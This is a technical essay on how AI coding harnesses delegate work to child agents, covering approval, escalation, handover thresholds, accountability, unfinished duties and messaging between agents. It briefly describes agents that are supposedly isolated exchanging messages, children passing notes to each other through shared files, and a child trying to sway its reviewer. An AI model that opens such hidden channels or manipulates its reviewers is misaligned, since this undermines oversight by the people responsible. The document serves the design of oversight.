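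In Tallam's design, an approver can accept or refuse a proposed action, rewrite it, make it wait for a condition, narrow the agent's permissions, or undo earlier steps. The developer could therefore let the fixer edit one function in the refund code and nothing else.

The control system can make this check at several points, from the first plan to the final record. Its last chance to stop an action without having to undo anything is just before the tool call takes effect. Tallam specifies that the system should save the exact call, a checkpoint and an idempotency token at that point. The token lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request, so if the connection fails after the developer approves a release, it can prevent the deployer from releasing twice.

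Tallam's definition of Escalate has no deadline, although the design's operations for pausing and deferring an action do. A child could therefore wait indefinitely for a developer who is away. In Hermes, according to Nous Research's *Security*, an approval prompt for a dangerous command expires after 300 seconds by default, and Hermes then denies the command. The agent may not retry on its own in that turn, but the user can ask for the action again, which creates a new prompt.

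Denying a child agent's requests by default is safe before it starts a deployment but less safe once it has updated the first of two servers, so the child should ask for everything it needs before it begins. A harness that ends stuck children also has to distinguish them from children waiting for an answer. Hermes interrupts a child that makes no progress for 450 seconds, or 1,200 if the child is using a tool.

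The situation can also change while the fixer waits. If the developer answers at 16:00, the fixer's token will have expired at 15:30, and another agent may have edited the file. The harness should check both the token and the file before it resumes the fixer. Tallam has tested a core part of the design, including how it narrows authority and records decisions, but leaves testing the full system with live agents to later work.

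### What a useful request contains

Whoever receives the request may not have followed the child's work. A useful request therefore contains:

- the child's identity and the task it is working on;
- what it lacks: a fact, help or permission;
- the exact question, or the exact action with its target;
- the reason the task requires it, with evidence that the recipient can check;
- what the child has already tried or finished;
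- the alternatives, and whether each one can be undone;
- what the child will do if nobody answers, and when.

For the refund code, the fixer might write:

> I'm the fixer on the payment upgrade, and I need the developer's permission to edit lines 88 to 94 of the refund code, which I was instructed not to change. Those lines call a function that the new library removes, so refunds will fail when the upgrade goes live. I would change only the function's name. The other thirteen calls are finished and their tests pass. The alternative is to stay on the old version. Unless the developer approves the edit, I will leave the refund code alone and report the upgrade as incomplete at 17:00.

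The developer can decide from this message alone. If the fixer had sent a shorter request for "access to the refund code", it would have asked for more authority than it needs and left out the consequence of refusing.

### A stopping rule for difficult work

A child agent can't easily judge its own competence, because it has to estimate its chance of success while it is still working. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats this as a problem of when to stop. A weaker model, the junior, works through a task and can hand it over to a stronger model, the senior, at any step. The junior doesn't resume afterwards, so the setup represents a transfer of work rather than a request for advice.

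The junior starts with an estimate based on how often it solves similar tasks. Each step then produces a signal, such as how uncertain the model is about its next token. The update uses odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the signal if the junior will succeed ÷ probability of the signal if it will fail)

If a child agent solves 60% of tasks of a given kind, its odds of success are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A signal that is twice as common in successful attempts as in failed ones doubles those odds to 3, a 75% chance of success. A model can be confident and wrong, so developers have to learn what each signal means from earlier attempts with known results.

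The junior then compares two expected costs:

cost of finishing alone = (T − t)κ + (1 − b)L

cost of handing over = γ + (1 − q)L

Here *b* is the junior's estimated chance of success and *q* is the senior's. *L* is the cost of a wrong answer, γ the cost of handing over and κ the cost of one step. The junior has taken *t* of *T* steps. Handing over is cheaper when:

b < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

Shaikh's simulation uses 40 steps and a senior that succeeds 90% of the time. If its costs are scaled so that a wrong answer costs $100, handing over costs $15 and each step costs $0.20. Handing over at any point then has an expected cost of $25, which is $15 for the handover plus $10 for the senior's 10% chance of a wrong answer.

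| Steps taken | Estimated chance of success | Expected cost of finishing alone | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | $7.80 + $25 = $32.80 | Hand over |
| 10 | 85% | $6 + $15 = $21 | Continue |
| 10 | 70% | $6 + $30 = $36 | Hand over |
| 40 | 76% | $0 + $24 = $24 | Keep the answer |

The threshold falls from 82.8% after the first step to 75% after the last. This simple rule is too hasty at the beginning, because it assumes that a junior that continues must continue to the end. In fact, the junior could spend another $0.20, see the next signal and then decide. A better rule includes that option:

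V_t(b) = min{γ + (1 − q)L, κ + E[V_{t+1}(b′)]}

V_t(b) is the lowest expected cost from step *t* onwards, b′ is the estimate after the next signal, and E is the average over the signals that might appear. A program can compute V_t(b) by working backwards from the last step, where the junior must either hand over or keep its answer. Shaikh proves that the best policy has one threshold for each step, assuming the signals are independent of one another once the outcome is fixed, but real signals don't meet this condition.

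With the costs above, the best threshold starts at 2%, rises to 8%, then jumps to 75% at the final step. The junior in the table's first row should therefore continue. In the simulation, the simple rule handed over 68% of tasks, got 93.4% right and cost $12.90 a task for steps and handovers. The better rule handed over 40%, got 96.0% right and cost $11.10. But the best policy depends heavily on prices. When Shaikh made each step ten times as expensive, the best policy handed over during the first half of the task almost regardless of the estimate.

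Errors in the estimate limit what any threshold can achieve. Under the simple rule, they add at most *L* times the average error to the expected cost of a decision, so an average error of 5 percentage points could add as much as $5. Shaikh simulated confident mistakes by giving some failing attempts the same signals as successful ones. When 30% of failing attempts looked like this, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The junior handed over in 37% of cases instead of 47%, although it needed more help.

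### Testing the rule on two coding models

Shaikh then tried a simpler version with real models. The junior was Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, and the senior was the 7-billion-parameter version. They worked on 257 short programming tasks from MBPP, a public benchmark with tests that check each answer. One policy handed work to the senior as soon as the junior's estimate fell below a fixed threshold. The other let the junior finish every answer and then handed over those with the lowest estimates.

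| Policy | Tasks solved | Tokens generated, compared with the junior alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Junior alone | 62.3% | 1.00 |
| Hand over after a complete answer | 75.0% | 1.41 |
| Hand over during the work | 74.7% | 0.98 |
| Senior alone | 80.9% | Not reported |

The mid-task handover policy transferred 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through the junior's answer. It saved tokens by ending attempts that were likely to fail. But the token count weights both models equally, and the tokens saved were from the junior, the smaller model, which is cheaper to run. The percentage saved in money would therefore be smaller than the percentage saved in tokens.

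The senior model solved 54 of the 97 tasks that the junior failed. Because both models failed the other 43, they would have solved only 83.3% of all tasks even with perfect decisions about when to hand over.

Shaikh had published three predictions before running the test:

- Handing over during the work would beat both handing over afterwards and choosing a model before the work begins. It beat handing over afterwards, but the test did not include the other comparison.
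- The estimate would improve as the work progressed. It did, almost steadily. A measure of how well it separated successes from failures rose from 0.51, where 0.5 is chance, to 0.76.
- The advantage would shrink as the estimates became less accurate. Shaikh did not test this on real models, so it is unconfirmed but has not failed. The simulated confident mistakes are the only evidence for it.

The second result is a problem for early escalation because the estimate is close to guesswork at the point where handing over would save the most. The test used a constant threshold, so it provides no evidence that the more complex stopping rule works better in practice. The test covered one benchmark and one pair of models, with one attempt per task.

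The senior attempted every task from the beginning, so the test doesn't show what happens when it receives the junior's unfinished work. That work might save time, or it might mislead the senior, as outdated notes misled Hu and Ramachandran's models.

Many commercial services don't provide the token probabilities that Shaikh's method needs, or provide them only after the model has finished. The shop could use a cruder signal, such as three failed attempts at the same test.

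### May a parent approve a child's request?

Claude Code doesn't let a parent agent approve a child's permission prompt. A child that asks at midnight to run one more test command may have to wait until morning for a person to approve it, even though its parent could answer in seconds.

The parent may also have more context for the request than the developer does. It wrote the fixer's brief and has information about why the command is necessary, while the developer may see only a line of shell code and the child's name. People also don't always review requests carefully. The 93% acceptance rate that Anthropic reported is compatible with many people approving without reading.

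Some products already let a model approve actions. In Hermes's default mode, a separate model assesses commands that match a list of dangerous patterns. It approves low-risk commands for one use, refuses clearly dangerous ones and refers uncertain cases to the user. Claude Code's auto mode also uses a separate model. These examples support automated approval, but neither product has the parent that assigned the work make the decision.

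The parent may share the child's mistake. If the parent wrongly told the child to add retries, a request to change the retry settings will look reasonable to the parent, while a separate reviewer might ask why the change is necessary. The parent also sees only what the child reports. If a web page has misled the child, the child's request may repeat the page's false explanation, and the parent has no independent evidence against it.

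The parent's own authority also limits what it can approve. If the parent isn't allowed to edit the refund code, it can't authorize the fixer to do so without breaking attenuation. Even if the parent is allowed to edit the code, it might not have permission to let others edit it. And when a server requires the developer's approval for a release, accepting the parent's approval instead would remove the second participant the rule is meant to require.

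Hermes is stricter with delegated work in at least one case. In a local session under its default settings, a script from a delegated child needs approval as a whole, while a script that the agent runs in direct response to the user's typed message does not, as long as the user is present to answer prompts. The user asked for the original task but may never have seen the instructions that led to the child's script.

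A workable compromise is to let the parent answer questions of fact and approve minor actions within limits the developer set in advance. Each action should be easy to undo and fall within authority that the parent holds and may pass on. The harness, not the parent's model, should check these conditions and record that the parent approved the action, so that nobody later mistakes the approval for the developer's.

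Under these limits, the parent could let the fixer run another test inside the sandbox or edit another test file, but it could not approve the refund edit or the release. If the developer expects to be away, they can approve specific actions in advance, such as the release of one exact version after all its tests pass. Anything else that needs the developer's approval should wait while the children continue with work that doesn't depend on it.

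## What current designs leave out

Even when the fixer has its context, permissions and a route for questions, the harness may have no record of whether the fixer accepted the job as described, who checked the result, or what the fixer left for someone else to do. People who delegate to each other track these things through contracts, job titles and handover notes. Researchers at Google DeepMind have described possible equivalents for AI agents.

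### Requirements for intelligent delegation

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that delegation involves more than splitting a task into pieces. Applied to a parent and child, their main requirements are:

- Transfer of authority: the child receives permission for only the resources its part of the task needs. The parent may also need a separate permission to pass a power on, because an agent that can use a tool may be a poor judge of who else should have it.
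- Responsibility: an agent answers for the whole task it was given, including any part it handed to others.
- Accountability: an unalterable record shows who delegated what to whom, even if nobody intended the outcome.
- Clear roles and boundaries: the brief states the child's role, its resource limits, how often it must report, and how far it may divide the task itself.
- Monitoring: before work starts, the two sides agree whether the parent will check only the final result or also the steps on the way.
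- Trust: the parent judges whether the child can do this task within its stated limits and its unstated purpose. Reputation is the public record of an agent's past work, so an agent with a good reputation may still not be trusted with a dangerous job.

The framework also includes "contract-first decomposition", under which a parent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. Otherwise the parent must keep splitting the task until an available check, such as an automated test, can verify each piece. This suits the fixer, because a test can check each call to the payment library. But two edits can pass their own tests and still charge a customer twice when they run together, so someone also has to check the combined result.

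Much of the paper concerns open markets, where agents from different companies bid for work and put money in escrow. A parent agent that starts a child through a tool call needs little of this. The paper reports no experiment, so it provides no evidence that following its framework would improve delegation. The framework is still useful as a checklist for existing products.

### Six products compared

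*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses as of July 2026, using a circulated copy for Claude Code. The table combines its findings with those of the guides and studies in earlier sections. "Not documented" means that none of these works describes the feature, though the product may have it.

| Product | Starting context | Identity | Lifespan | Authority | Route for escalation |
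| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Fresh start or fork | Stored definition, instance identifier, optional notes | Most children can resume | Most of the parent's tools, under the session's rules | Questions to the parent, permission requests to the user |
| Codex CLI | Fresh start, full history or recent turns | Role file, thread linked to its parent | With some models, the parent can resume or close it | Same as the parent's | Approval requests to the parent's reviewer |
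| OpenCode | New session; inherited history not documented | Stored definition, session linked to its parent | Can resume | Same as the parent's in tests | Not documented |
| Gemini CLI | Not documented | Stored definition | Generalist: 10 minutes or 20 turns; resuming not documented | From almost none to the parent's | Not documented |
| Hermes | Fresh start | Task identifier | One task | Only tools the parent has, with some removed | Issues listed in the final summary |
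| Deep Agents | Fresh start or fork | Stored definition | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |

When Codex forks an agent, the harness can copy the whole conversation or only the last few turns, and it filters out the parent's intermediate tool calls and reasoning. The child therefore gets a selection of the parent's context rather than the full copy that "fork" implies. A fixer started this way could still have the developer's remark about the refund code, but not the logs that surrounded it.

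Tests in *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that child agents in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI inherit their parents' permissions.

All six products settle at least some of the five decisions. But none of the table's sources describes a dedicated record of a child's acceptance of its task, the duties it leaves behind, or who should take over from its parent.

### Accepting or refusing a task

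Claude Code has no separate step where a child agrees to the terms before it starts work. The child can still refuse. If the parent asks the fixer to edit the refund code, the fixer can explain why it won't and end its run. But a child counts as "finished" once it returns a report, so the parent has to read the report to tell a refusal from a result.

Tomašev and colleagues want the agent that gives a task and the agent that receives it to negotiate before either commits. Their contracts protect both, with terms for cancellation and for renegotiation if circumstances change. Foster (2026) similarly argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that agents need contracts in addition to the protocols that connect ordinary programs, and negotiation in addition to scheduling.

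The ability to refuse matters because models tend to comply. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference", from the study of organisations, for the range of instructions that someone carries out without examining them. They argue that for current models, the zone covers any request that doesn't clearly violate a safety filter or the system's instructions. A small misunderstanding can then grow as it passes down a chain. For example, the developer might ask the parent to stop losing customers to declined cards. The parent tells the fixer to retry declined cards, and the fixer tells its child to retry every card five times. No agent has broken a rule, but the shop may now charge some customers repeatedly.

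The paper's remedy is for agents to challenge requests that are permitted but ambiguous in context. This may be hard for a child agent. In aviation, a steep "authority gradient" between a senior and a junior colleague can keep the junior from voicing concerns, and the paper suggests that a model's tendency to agree could have the same effect.

In a simple version of acceptance, the child would answer "accept", "accept with exceptions" or "decline" before it starts. The fixer could accept the upgrade except for the refund code, and the harness would record that the parent is still responsible for that code. The child can check for missing files, tools and permissions immediately, so this would catch those problems early.

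A child agent's acceptance of a task would be a poor guide to its competence, which Shaikh's method could barely estimate at the start of a task. Asking for acceptance also requires another model call, and a model that complies with nearly everything will probably accept nearly everything.

### Who answers for the result

Delegating a task redistributes responsibility for it without removing any, as Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, points out. In Tomašev and colleagues' framework, agents answer for results one link at a time. Suppose the parent delegates to the fixer, and the fixer has a child of its own run the payment tests:

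1. The fixer checks the test run and obtains a signed statement from its child.
2. It completes its own work and sends the code to the parent with that statement.
3. The parent checks the code, then uses the statement to check that the fixer verified its child's work properly.

If the child skipped a test and a customer pays twice, the parent holds the fixer accountable, and the fixer can't excuse itself by blaming the child. The fixer can then hold its child accountable. The signature shows which agent made the statement, but not whether the tests were good, so the parent still depends on the fixer's ability to check them. The paper suggests having an independent body certify how an agent monitors others.

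This chain of blame works poorly inside one company. The shop runs all three agents, and none of them has money to compensate a customer, so responsibility has to end with a person or with the shop itself. For long chains, the framework proposes "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask the person it acts for to renew its authority. The shop's own agents can only stop and ask. Accepting liability could suit a refund agent that another company runs and insures.

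The boundary between companies also affects who can correct a mistake. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems where one organisation governs every agent, systems where several organisations share rules, and open environments with no central authority. The shop can stop and inspect any agent in the first kind of system, but in the other two it has to rely on agreements or public infrastructure.

Naming a responsible person is not enough if that person has no real control. Tomašev and colleagues warn against a "moral crumple zone", in which a human expert is in the chain only to absorb the blame. A developer who approves a release based on the message "upgrade complete, all tests pass" is close to that position. Mateescu's conditions for legitimate delegation would give the developer more information and control. They include that a user must be able to reconstruct what the agents did and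 under which authority, and to interrupt, revise or refuse their actions. These conditions are also a conceptual proposal.

Credentials and logs can show that the fixer made an edit, but they may not show whether anyone checked it before relying on it. The shop could record much of what it needs in one line, such as "accepted by the parent at 15:40 after a full test run, release approved by the developer at 16:20". That entry would identify who should explain a double charge and what evidence they had.

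### The fixer's unfinished duty

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes work that closes when an agent delivers its result from work that stays open through later stages and events. On the AndroidWorld benchmark, for example, the task of sending a text message closes when the phone's database records the message. The fixer's job also seems to close on delivery, because the parent asked only for edited code and passing tests, but it can still leave something open.

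Suppose the shop switches to the new library on a Monday. Some payments that began under the old version are still settling, and their results arrive in the old format, so the fixer adds a temporary adapter to convert them. The adapter treats every declined card as permanently declined, so the shop turns away customers whose cards might work on a second attempt. The shop can accept that for a week, but someone must remove the adapter after the last of the old payments settles on Friday.

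1. On Monday at 15:20, the fixer returns its report, which ends with "remove the adapter after Friday". This sentence is the only record of the duty.
2. At 15:40, the parent tells the developer that the upgrade is complete and all tests pass. It doesn't mention the adapter.
3. At 16:30, the deployer puts the new code live. The job is over, and the harness retires the fixer but keeps the log of its conversation, as L3M does.
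4. On Friday, the last old payment settles. The fixer can no longer run, the parent has ended, and the watcher checks only for new versions of the library.
5. Three weeks later, the developer investigates a fall in sales. The log shows that the fixer added the adapter and had noted that it must come out.

The developer can use the log to find the cause, but the log could not get the adapter removed on time. Foster identifies a related gap in the operating-system process, which some harnesses use as a model for agents. In that model, a process simply terminates, and the system has no concept of a goal that might make the process worth continuing.

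Several existing features come close to preserving the duty. A Claude Code fixer with a memory directory could write the duty there, but the next fixer might not start until the next upgrade. According to Barbaste and colleagues, children in Hermes cannot write to memory, so the parent would have to save the duty. The main agent can also search the transcripts of past sessions, as *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes, but something has to prompt the search. Claude Code's agent teams share a task list, which could hold the duty while the session lasts. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026), a manual for long-lived teams, is meant to address such teams' loss of state and notes the same limitation in Codex.

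For a continuing responsibility, Xu and colleagues would have the task specify the conditions to maintain, the period, and the criteria for closing or renewing it. A record of the adapter could apply the same idea:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Duty | Remove the adapter from the payment code |
| When | After the last old payment settles, expected Friday |
| Current holder | The fixer |
| Next holder | The developer |
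| Authority needed | Edit one file and release the change |
| Evidence that it is done | Tests pass without the adapter, and the live code no longer contains it |
| If nobody acts | Alert the developer again on Monday |

The harness could then enforce a rule at retirement. If O(c) is the set of child c's open duties, the harness may retire c only when:

O(c) = ∅

A duty leaves the set when someone shows that it is done, someone entitled to cancel it does so, or a new holder accepts it. Hermes already does something similar with the running programs that a finishing child passes to its parent.

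The new holder also needs the authority to do the work. The fixer's token expired on Monday afternoon, and a retired agent can't grant a new one. Giving the duty to the watcher would mean letting a long-lived agent edit payment code. It would be better to have a schedule alert the developer on Friday, and have the developer start a new fixer that can edit only the adapter file.

The fixer could crash before the retirement check, so the harness should save each duty as soon as the fixer states it. The fixer might also fail to state a duty. A required "unfinished duties" field in its report would prompt it to do so, but the fixer could leave the field empty, so the reviewer should also look for temporary code.

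### Who takes over from a parent

If a parent ends early, the harness may assign any orphaned children a new parent to receive their reports. To take over the job, the new parent also needs the developer's instructions, the corrections the old parent sent, the children's unanswered questions, the remaining budget, and any duties the old parent had accepted.

Tomašev and colleagues propose naming a backup in advance. If an agent misses a deadline for proving its progress, the contract moves the task and the payment to the backup. The clause covers any agent that has received a task, including the parent, which the developer assigned to do the upgrade. The developer could therefore name a second agent to take over if the parent stops reporting.

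The backup would first have to find the children. Codex stores the links between parents and children, according to Barbaste and colleagues, so the backup could in principle recover the tree, but those links don't include what the old parent promised each child. If the old parent told the fixer to wait for an answer about retries, the backup has to find that message in the old conversation, or the fixer may wait indefinitely.

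The StuLife results give some reason to expect that a successor can manage with a complete record. But the agents in that experiment handed over their work deliberately. A parent that crashes can't write a handover note, so the harness has to build the record during the work.

A successor can rely on the developer's approval to release one exact version, provided the harness checks that the version hasn't changed. But if the developer wrote "go ahead when it looks ready", the successor should ask again, because the developer was relying on the old parent's judgement.

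A parent that seems to have crashed may only have lost its connection. If it returns after the backup takes over, the fixer could receive conflicting orders from both. Distributed databases handle a similar problem by numbering each new leader and rejecting messages from earlier ones. A harness could do the same, blocking the original parent's orders to the fixer once the backup has taken over.

### What siblings may tell each other

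A task tree links each child to its parent but not to its siblings. If a parent has 20 children, the tree records 20 links, but the siblings form 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2) that could exchange information.

Products give agents different ways to communicate with each other. Named children in Claude Code can message each other. Codex labels each message between agents as a new task, a message, a follow-up or a result. Hermes has a "swarm" mode in which several workers run as separate programs and leave structured comments on a shared board. A verifier then checks their work, and another agent combines it. Barbaste and colleagues describe how these channels carry messages, but they don't describe rules about what one sibling may tell another.

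Direct messages between child agents can save work. If one fixer discovers that the payment tests hang without a test server, it can warn the others without filling the parent's context or relying on the parent to repeat the warning accurately. But the same channel could carry the fixer's opinion of its own code to the reviewer, or customer records to a child that can post on a public website.

Child agents without a message tool can still communicate if they can edit the same repository, because they can leave each other notes in a file. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages.

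The shop could set rules by the kind of message:

| Message from a sibling | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| A fact about the work | Deliver it with the sender's name and the source of the fact |
| A request that would change the recipient's task | Send it to the parent |
| A claim that the user approved something | Deliver it, but give it no authority |
| Customer data or keys | Deliver it only if the recipient may already read them |
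| The fixer's defence of its own work | Hold it until the reviewer has reported |

The harness can add the sender's name and check the recipient's permissions, but it can't reliably determine whether "the provider confirmed that double charges are impossible" is a fact or an attempt to reassure the reviewer. For reviews, it is simpler to block every message from the fixer until the reviewer finishes, and to give the reviewer a separate copy of the code.

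The harness should also keep the messages it delivers. If the reviewer approves a faulty change because a sibling told it that a test had passed, anyone who sees only the approval in the record would blame the reviewer alone.

### Are these records worth the cost?

One could reply that most child agents are short-lived workers that search some files, write a report and end, so recording their acceptance, duties and successors would be needless overhead.

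Evidence on how developers use child agents gives this reply some support. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found 450 definitions of child agents in 131 repositories, but no stored memory files for any of them. *SWE Atlas* (2026) tested coding agents on questions about large codebases, which require searching many modules. Claude Code started at least one child in 96.5% of attempts with Opus 4.6 and 98.9% with Sonnet 4.6. Gemini CLI, which also had a delegation tool, did so in about 1% of attempts or fewer. A child that helps answer such a question usually has nothing left to do once it reports.

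These figures don't show how often children leave duties behind. Developers may keep memory files on their own machines, outside the repositories. Even where there is no memory file, there may be a duty that nobody recorded.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a "complexity floor", below which tasks that are short, predictable and of little consequence skip the framework, because the negotiation and checking could cost more than the task is worth. Suppose a search costs 2 cents, and recording its acceptance and completion takes two model calls at 1 cent each. The records would double the cost of the search, which the parent could repeat for 2 cents if it failed.

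A tool call and a saved transcript are enough for the researcher agent in the payment upgrade. It changes nothing outside its own context, its parent is waiting for the report, someone can easily check or repeat the search, and the shop runs every agent involved.

A child agent that runs only briefly may still need lasting records. The deployer runs for four minutes and leaves behind the code that takes customers' money. The fixer finishes in an afternoon and leaves an adapter that someone has to remove. The shop should decide whether to keep a child's records based on what will remain after the child ends, including changed systems, promises to other people and work that depends on a future event.

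Even then, the records can be short. The harness can save, without calling a model, who started a child, when it ended and who accepted its result. For the fixer, the only extra text the model would have to write is the entry about the adapter. Signed statements and negotiated contracts are more useful when another company's agent does the work, because the shop can't read that agent's transcript or stop the agent.
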